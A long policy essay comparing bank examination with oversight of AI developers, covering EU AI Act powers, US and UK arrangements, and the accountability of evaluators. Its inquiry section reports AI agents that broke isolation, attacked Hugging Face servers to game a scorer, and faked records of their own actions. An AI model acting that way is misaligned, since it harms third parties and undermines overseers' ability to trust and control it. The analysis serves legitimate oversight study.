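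The developer's power to end access is the most troubling part of the criticism, because it may influence evaluators even if it is never used. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood have partly confirmed this. They said that when they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

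They were honest to disclose this, and their reasoning is defensible, because a harsh report that ended all outside access might leave the public worse informed. Bank examiners have also softened their criticism, as the recordings from Goldman Sachs suggest, but they did not have to worry that the bank would end their access. An evaluator's right to publish is worth less if using it can lead to a loss of access. Anthropic could reduce this pressure without waiting for a law by committing to a fixed term, a long notice period and, if it ends the arrangement early, a public explanation with a reply from METR.

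## Government powers to inspect AI developers

The European Commission can force an AI developer to hand over documents or withdraw a model, which no evaluator working under contract at Anthropic or OpenAI can do. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, a European Union law that covers companies offering general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. No American or British authority has such broad powers over AI developers, although some American states have begun to require reports and audits.

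### The European Commission's powers over models

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By comparison, the OCC alone had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan in 2012.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of these models must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

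If the European Commission's AI Office suspects that a developer's monitors miss much of what its AI agents do, it can begin by asking for documents. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission demand the records that the law requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline. The developer must answer, and remains responsible for mistakes even if its lawyers wrote the reply.

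If the documents do not settle the question, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, even when nobody suspects a breach. A panel of scientists that advises the Commission can prompt such an evaluation by sending a formal alert.

In July, the Commission set out how far this access can go in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, including source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. On paper, this goes further than METR's access at Anthropic, which excludes the model's architecture. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over its weights if officials could answer their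 question by prompting the model.

To keep its test questions private, the Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research know the companies' systems well partly through such contracts. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between experts with more experience of the systems and experts who are more independent. A developer can object to the Commission's choice of expert but cannot make the choice itself.

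Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The article calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

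The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €30 billion of turnover could owe €900 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Before imposing a fine, it must show the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

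### Entering offices and questioning staff

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, gave the AI Office some powers closer to those of a bank examiner on a visit. Officials can enter a company's business premises, copy its records and ask staff for spoken explanations, which the officials can record (EUR-Lex). If the company obstructs them, they can call on national authorities and, where appropriate, the police. A company that refuses an inspection or gives incomplete answers faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

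These powers cover AI systems, meaning products such as ChatGPT, when the same company or group made both the product and the underlying model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, distinguishes them from the powers over models, which rely on information requests, evaluations and corrective measures. The premises inspected must also be in the EU, while Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their research in the United States. An official could question staff in a European office about a product but could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco to ask about a training run.

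### What the Commission must keep secret

The European Commission's *Recital 167* calls on everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. American banking law goes further and makes the whole file secret. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require a developer to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a version that others may read. If the developer does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential.

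The Commission can also disclose protected information when there is an overriding interest. It must give the company a week to object, but can still order disclosure over an objection by a reasoned decision. This is closer to the Baumeister judgment than to the American exemption for examination reports, because secrecy depends on the harm that disclosure would cause. But the articles on requests, evaluations and measures do not require the Commission to publish what it finds, so the public might not learn that it had evaluated a model.

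### The first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the European Commission relied on AI developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI approached the Commission earlier that year to offer access to a new model, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model had progressed more slowly over four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it had access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

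The Commission made its first formal requests for information in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that leading developers had to answer questions about security, safety and copyright. Mondaq describes one set of requests about outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

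Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Each request Mätzler describes was titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing because a company may decline to answer a "simple request" under the separate rules for AI systems. Article 91 has no such category and obliges the developer to answer, so Mondaq treats the August requests as legally binding.

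All the leading companies had replied by 9 November, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, spoke to journalists in Lisbon. On 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about attacks by their agents. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

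OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to the AI Office, but Virkkunen said the office still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents cannot solve that problem, because a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI, for example, took two months to understand the traffic its staff saw in May.

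It is also unclear how far the Act applies to these attacks. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and notes that lawyers contested the Act's reach. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts much of the research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Keeping that model off the European market would not have prevented the attack, which its agents carried out during an internal test.

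The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. Informal advice can fix a problem quickly if the company agrees, but it did not stop Silicon Valley Bank from breaching its interest-rate limits.

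In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaign groups and researchers urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Until officials do so, Europe will not be making full use of its legal powers.

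### Reports and audits in American states

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office. They must also send that office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers choose whether to use outside evaluators and what to show them, but must disclose the extent of that use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require a developer to delay a model solely because an evaluation is worrying.

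SB 813, another California measure, follows the regulatory-market design that Hadfield discusses. The state would approve private organisations to assess developers, and developers could choose whether to take part. A developer that was assessed badly could lose the organisation's approval, which is a much weaker consequence than an order to withdraw the model.

AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. The register would help buyers and officials find out who offers audits and make complaints easier to trace. But it would not assign an auditor to any developer or give auditors a right to see a developer's records.

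New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers can leave trade secrets out of what they publish. As in California, a company that wants an outside assessment chooses the assessor and agrees with them on access. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

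New York has also created an AI office in its Department of Financial Services, the regulator that fined Goldman Sachs $50 million over the leaked examination files. The office can make rules, publish an annual report and charge developers fees. The department has long examined banks, but the RAISE Act does not give it examiners who work permanently inside AI companies.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit is well suited to checking whether a company follows its written procedures, because these change slowly, but less suited to catching a danger that can arise between audits, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

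### Washington's voluntary accord

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI, which the Associated Press described as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, but no official can enforce these promises in court. An auditor who found that a company had ignored its controls could tell the board, but the accord would not require the board to act.

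Reuters reported in September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. In such an inquiry, the agency can compel a company to produce documents and its staff to testify under oath. It can investigate, for example, whether a company misled customers about its safeguards. But it investigates suspected breaches of the laws it enforces and has no general duty to monitor a developer's models from month to month.

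The FRONTIER Act would give officials new authority, but it is still a bill in Congress. For now, a federal official who wants to inspect an AI model before release generally needs the developer's agreement or grounds for an investigation under an existing law.

### British testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including partnerships that the British government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Such agreements can give the institute deep access to a model before its release, and the institute can start work without first proving that a law applies.

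A developer can refuse to give the institute access to a model, offer a less capable version or allow too little time for testing. The institute can criticise the developer or decline to vouch for the model, but it cannot order a delay. Like METR, it has to consider whether a harsh public report would make companies less willing to cooperate next time. But the government behind the institute, unlike METR, could ask Parliament for compulsory powers, which gives companies some reason to keep cooperating.

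### Which of a bank supervisor's powers exist for AI

| Power | American bank supervisors | European Commission | American state and federal authorities | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous access | Yes, at the largest banks | No permanent teams; access for particular evaluations | No permanent teams | Only by agreement |
| Compelled testimony | Yes | Spoken answers during inspections of AI products in the EU; otherwise information requests | Yes, in investigations by the FTC or state attorneys general | No |
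| Secret findings | Secret by law | Business secrets protected; some disclosure possible | Some reports confidential; safety frameworks public | Depends on agreements with developers |
| Orders to stop | Yes | Can keep a model off the EU market or have it withdrawn | Only after legal proceedings | No |
| Fees on the industry | Yes | No general fee; can reclaim costs when an AI product breaks the rules | New York can charge developers | No |

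The most obvious gap in the Commission's powers is continuous access. The Commission can obtain very deep access, but only after it has chosen a model and a purpose. It has no equivalent of the examiners who read a large bank's internal reports every day and might notice something nobody had asked about.

The European Commission's power to stop a model differs from a bank supervisor's. An American agency can order a bank to end an unsafe practice anywhere in its business, including one that customers never see. The Commission's clearest powers concern whether a model is available in Europe. It could try to order a developer to reduce the risk from dangerous internal use, but the developer might argue that the AI Act does not cover that use.

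### Auditing a claim and choosing the question

An auditor usually starts with a claim a company has made about itself. If a developer states that it monitors 95 per cent of its agents' activity, an auditor can count the activity and check the figure. A developer that expects an audit has less reason to exaggerate. But the audit may not reveal whether the unmonitored 5 per cent includes the agents with access to the most sensitive systems.

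A supervisor can ask why the company left out that 5 per cent, read staff messages about the decision and make the same inquiry at other developers. Wills's proposed supervisors would have this freedom. It matters because an auditor who only confirmed that JPMorgan had calculated its new risk measure as described might have missed the more important question of why the bank had changed the measure during a limit breach.

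An official's authority, rather than her legal title, determines whether she mostly checks compliance or can also investigate questions of her own choosing. When the European Commission requests documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it is mostly checking compliance, because it can ask only for information relevant to the Act. When it investigates a systemic risk under Article 92, it can choose a question that the developer has never addressed. An Illinois auditor with broad access could also be valuable, but she would still need an official to act on her findings.

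### Objections to stronger powers

Opponents of stronger powers can point to the cost. Mätzler writes that the Commission's "simple" request was less simple than its title suggested. A company that operates worldwide may also have to answer similar questions from regulators in the EU, California and New York. Small developers would find this hardest. Governments could reduce the burden by agreeing on a common incident report and limiting intensive supervision to the largest companies. Fees could then pay for specialists without taxpayers' money, although a regulator that can always charge more may have too little reason to work efficiently.

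The risk of leaks is a more serious objection, especially when officials have access to a model's weights. The Commission's power to turn off a developer's logs adds to this risk, because the company might be unable to tell whether an evaluator had copied something. Officials could lower the risk by keeping their own tamper-proof record of their actions. The regulation lets them disable logs only as far as the evaluation requires, so they could hide their test questions while still recording any attempt to copy files.

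Critics also fear that inspections would slow down useful products and leave a country behind its rivals. A cautious official has more to lose from approving a dangerous model than from delaying a good one. This is a strong argument against requiring official permission for every release, but a weaker one against letting officials ask questions and run tests, which need not delay a model unless they find a problem. The open letter's signatories argue that full enforcement would even benefit European companies. That may be true if customers trust supervised products more, but the Commission hasn't been enforcing these rules long enough to show it.

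Compulsion might also damage cooperation. Engineers who talk freely with an evaluator may bring a lawyer to a meeting with someone who can fine their employer. A developer might keep its best models out of Europe. Governments can keep some conversations informal, as the AI Office does, and protect staff who volunteer information. But a purely voluntary system lets any company refuse inspection, including the one most worried about what an inspector might find.

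## How overseers who work in secret are held to account

Because examination files are secret, outsiders find a bank examiner's work almost as hard to judge as the bank itself. American law therefore lets a few outsiders read the files, restricts what examiners may own and borrow and what jobs they may take next, and requires an investigation whenever a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum. Few such rules apply to evaluators working inside AI developers, although some of these evaluators have used models without the usual safeguards.

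### The review after a costly failure

If a failed bank costs the fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must investigate that agency. Inspectors general work inside their agencies but independently of the managers, although the Federal Reserve's inspector general is appointed by its chair. The statute, available on govinfo, requires the report to explain why the bank's problems caused such a loss and recommend how to prevent another. The report must also cover the agency's use of "prompt corrective action", a set of legal steps that get stricter as a bank's capital falls. When a bank has almost no capital left, its supervisor has 90 days to close it or record why another course would work better.

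The inspector general has six months from the day the loss becomes apparent to report on it. A copy of the report goes to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and to any member of Congress who asks. The version that the public can request must include examiners' opinions, but the agency may remove trade secrets and the names of ordinary customers.

The threshold was $25 million when GAO (1995) suggested that Congress consider whether the reviews were worth their cost. Congress set it at $200 million for 2010 and 2011, when many banks were failing, and then lowered it in two steps. It can still rise to $75 million for a year if an inspector general expects more than 30 reviews and cannot handle them. A higher threshold keeps the work manageable, but a smaller share of failures then gets a full review in the years when supervision may have gone wrong most widely.

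Two members of the FDIC's Office of Inspector General (OIG) describe how the office reviews bank failures in the FDIC podcast *Material Loss Reviews* (2024). Reviewers usually go back five years and follow a standard template based on the parts of the CAMELS rating. They check whether examiners spotted the weaknesses that made the bank fail, recommended corrections, and took stronger action if the bank ignored them.

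Signature Bank and First Republic both failed in the spring of 2023, but reviews of the two failures reached different conclusions. Signature had poor plans for raising emergency cash and had not responded to the FDIC's recommendations. First Republic had robust plans, and both the public and its regulators generally thought it was well managed. Yet the FDIC OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) put the loss at $2.4 billion for Signature and $15.6 billion for First Republic. The size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to how badly supervisors did.

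These reviews had some effect. Both banks had lost their deposits in a run, so the inspector general proposed that the FDIC consider warning triggers other than falling capital. The FDIC issued guidance on what examiners should do when a bank does not act on their recommendations. An agency can reject an inspector general's recommendations, but it has to send the inspector general evidence that it has carried out the ones it accepts.

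The system's main weakness is that it requires a review only when the fund takes a loss. JPMorgan's shareholders bore its $6.2 billion trading loss in 2012, so this law required no review, and the inspectors general who investigated did so by choice. It is also unclear how much supervisors learn from the reviews. FDIC OIG (2004) reported on causes that recurred across ten failures between 1993 and 2003. Two decades later, FDIC OIG (2025) made four more recommendations after Republic First Bank failed at an estimated cost of $667 million, but nobody can count the failures that earlier reviews helped prevent.

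Congress once required GAO to check the accuracy of at least one of these reviews every year. Since 1996, GAO has decided for itself when to check them, according to the amendment notes on CounselStack.

### Auditors who read a sample of the files

GAO can also investigate supervisors when no bank has failed, and it does not need to review every file. For one report, it compared documents from selected examinations between 2014 and 2016 with the agencies' own procedures. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision*, published in 2019, examined how well the OCC guarded against regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee.

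The OCC then had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks. GAO's auditors interviewed 69 OCC staff and read the working papers of three examinations. In two of them, examiners had proposed supervisory findings that were left out of the final letter to the bank, and the papers contained no record of the team's discussions. One letter was apparently the ninth version, and OCC policy had required the team to delete the earlier eight.

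Bankers also sometimes bypassed the examiners and went to senior officials. Six of the 69 staff said that some of these officials dealt with the bank directly and might not tell the examination team. The OCC did not require the officials to document these conversations.

None of this proves that a bank talked its way out of a finding. The examiners may have been wrong, or the bank may already have started to fix the problem, as the papers suggested in one case. But a later reader could not tell whether the examiners had honestly changed their minds or had done the bank a favour.

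GAO made nine recommendations to the OCC. According to GAO, the OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three, but had carried out seven by 2023. Examiners must now record why a proposed finding did not reach the bank. The OCC still did not track informal recommendations, which a bank is free to ignore. Some bankers earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings, so they have reason to push for informal recommendations instead. Informal advice on interest-rate risk had little effect at Silicon Valley Bank.

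Record-keeping can go too far. Tarullo warns that when agencies standardise examiners' work to monitor it, they may discourage the judgement that makes supervision useful. An examiner who has to defend every finding she drops may propose fewer findings. Keeping old drafts is much less demanding, though, and OCC officials told GAO that they knew of no extra cost.

### Congress and the right to appeal

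Congressional committees can demand confidential files and publish what they learn, as Senate investigators did after JPMorgan's losses. That inquiry worked well, but the losses were already widely known. A committee has a small staff and many subjects to cover, so it is unlikely to notice an examination that the agency quietly dropped.

A 1994 law requires each banking agency to let banks appeal against examination findings to officials who do not report to the people who made them. The Federal Reserve has a separate procedure for stress test results, which Morgan Stanley used in 2025 to reduce its capital buffer. Appeals can catch supervisors who are too harsh but not those who are too lenient, because banks do not appeal against ratings that are too generous.

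Complaints about leniency usually have to come from examiners. At the OCC, an examiner who cannot settle a disagreement with her team leader can take it to an ombudsman outside the chain of command, though not anonymously. Carmen Segarra's dispute with her superiors at the New York Fed became public through her lawsuit and secret recordings.

### Shares, loans and the next job

Examiners generally may not own shares in the banks they supervise. Criminal law also forbids them to borrow from a bank they examine, with exceptions for credit cards and home loans on ordinary terms.

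These rules depend heavily on honest disclosure. In 2024 Robert Brian Thompson, a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, pleaded guilty to trading bank shares on confidential information and to lying about his investments on official forms. He had been trading for more than three years. GAO had wanted the OCC to check for conflicts of interest whenever it chose an examination team, but the OCC objected that this would shift responsibility away from the employee. By October 2024 the OCC was planning to add data on conflicts to its staffing system, but the project was late. Thompson's case suggests that relying on the employee alone is unwise, although checking his forms would not have caught him either, because he had falsified them.

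Examiners with senior responsibility for a particular bank must wait a year after leaving their agency before taking a paid job at that bank. Less senior examiners face weaker restrictions. An agency can enforce these restrictions only if it knows where departing examiners go to work. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC did not collect this information, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020), so the FDIC could not easily tell when to review a departing examiner's papers for signs of favouritism. Goldman Sachs assigned Rohit Bansal to work for a bank he had examined, despite a restriction of this kind.

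Examiner rotation also has gaps. At the OCC, a team leader ranking below the lead examiner could spend ten years examining a bank's lending and then another ten examining a different part of the same bank.

### Which checks apply to AI evaluators

Public bodies that oversee AI developers are subject to some of these checks. Parliamentary committees can question the UK AI Security Institute, and EU courts can overturn the European Commission's decisions. Private evaluators such as METR have no inspector general, and no law makes their staff wait before joining a developer they have assessed. METR refuses AI companies' money voluntarily.

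The main check on a private evaluator is that other people can read and criticise its reports, and confidentiality weakens this check. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report, it asked the company to confirm the assumptions its assessment depended on, but could not publish the answers. For a later report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged whether Anthropic's redactions were justified and whether they hid anything important. This helps readers decide how far to trust Anthropic, but they still have to trust METR's account of the hidden passages.

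### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The nearest equivalent to a review after a bank failure is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited the investigators, though no law required it to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains the terms of the investigation.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the company's own investigation and repairs.

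Within those limits, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a software store that the agents had turned into a message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents attacked Hugging Face's servers to look for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts,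 agents faked parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, or question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had encrypted it and closed it to researchers. To find out how much of the agents' activity they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. The agreed scope excluded the agents' use of similar boards since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

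Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most or all of the remaining attackers, to help with their analysis. The researchers did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own account the same day. The investigators had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims.

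| | Review of a failed American bank | Inquiry into the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A loss to the insurance fund of more than $50 million | OpenAI's invitation |
| Investigator | The supervising agency's inspector general | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher |
| Subject | The cause of the loss and the quality of supervision | Seven agreed questions, mainly about the agents |
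| Time allowed | Six months | Six days on site; published four weeks after the agreement |
| Redactions | Trade secrets and customers' names | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Follow-up | The agency must show that it has carried out the recommendations it accepted | None required |

The inquiry was fast, and it gave the public far more detail about the agents' reasoning than OpenAI was required to provide. But it didn't assess how well a supervisor had done, as an inspector general would, because OpenAI had no outside supervisor in July. Both companies have now admitted evaluators, but if one of those evaluators missed a danger, nobody would have a duty to find out why. Anthropic might even invite METR to investigate an incident that METR's own six staff had failed to foresee. The companies could avoid this by naming in advance an investigator who has no other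 role there, and by agreeing what level of harm would start an inquiry.

### What an evaluator could do with a model

Almost anyone could use an AI model with its safeguards removed, unlike a stolen examination report, which is useful mainly to someone who has business with the bank. During the inquiry, OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with the analysis, so the company gave the investigators one version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters and another without its usual restrictions. It also raised their limit to 400 million tokens, or fragments of text, per minute.

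Nothing suggests that they misused any of this. But a dishonest evaluator could have diverted a thousandth of that allowance, or 400,000 tokens per minute, to finding flaws in some company's software, and the volume alone would hardly have revealed this. An evaluator could also sell weights or training methods to a rival or a foreign government. If she learned that a developer was about to delay a model, she could trade the shares of its suppliers and competitors, much as Thompson traded bank shares. Trade secret law covers the sale of a model's weights, but it less clearly covers someone who runs an unreleased model for her own purposes.

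OpenAI kept evaluators on its premises in both of its summer trials. This makes copying harder, but it also lets the company see when evaluators come and whom they meet. Bank supervisors have struggled with the same choice. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that in late 2017 the head of the OCC dropped a plan to move examiners out of the largest banks' offices, saying it was not practical.

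A log of every request an evaluator makes would help expose misuse and might deter it. But a company that reads the log during the evaluation will learn which weakness she has found, and can prepare its answer or tamper with the evidence. An independent custodian could hold the log instead and open it only when there was reason to suspect misuse.

Developers could also extend two-person approval to evaluators who use unrestricted models. If one approver works for the developer, the developer can block a test it dislikes, but if both work for the evaluator, the developer has to trust them not to collude. Dividing access to information would limit what one person could steal, but each evaluator would understand less of the company. JPMorgan's two supervisors had this problem without intending it.

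Vetting can keep out people with criminal records, debts or shares in a rival, but a company that does its own vetting can also exclude a critic and call it a security decision. American bank agencies vet their own examiners, and the bank has no part in the decision. A government office could vet AI evaluators, although it might be slow and could exclude people for political reasons. Vetting is also a poor guide to what someone will do years later, as a trusted senior member of staff. Of these four safeguards, an independently held log seems to reduce overseers' independence the least, and vetting by the developer the most.

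### Working for rival developers

The case for barring evaluators from serving rival companies, at least for a time, is that no log can record what an evaluator remembers. METR, for example, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October 2026, a study of OpenAI's monitoring two days later, and another review of Anthropic on 5 November. Even a careful person who had worked on all three would find it hard to forget one company's methods while advising the other.

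A ban has drawbacks beyond the loss of comparisons. An evaluator who may work with only one developer has more to lose if that developer ends the arrangement. A waiting period would also require more evaluators, who are scarce. Suppose four developers each had six evaluators, who switched developers every year to avoid growing too close to any one of them. If they had to wait a year before starting at the next one, the system would need 48 people instead of 24.

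The OCC assigns most of its large-bank examiners to a single bank, but specialists called lead experts work across several. AI evaluators could divide their work similarly. The evaluators at each developer would answer the same question, such as how long staff took to notice a simulated incident. They would send the result, without describing how the monitoring works, to a colleague who compares results across developers. A rule could then bar individual evaluators from serving two developers at once, but it could not bar their whole organisation from doing so unless a public agency made the comparison.

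The colleague in the middle might see that one developer was much slower than the others but would have to ask the local team why. She would also know more than anyone else about the weaknesses of every leading developer, so the rules on shares, logging and future jobs should be strictest for her.
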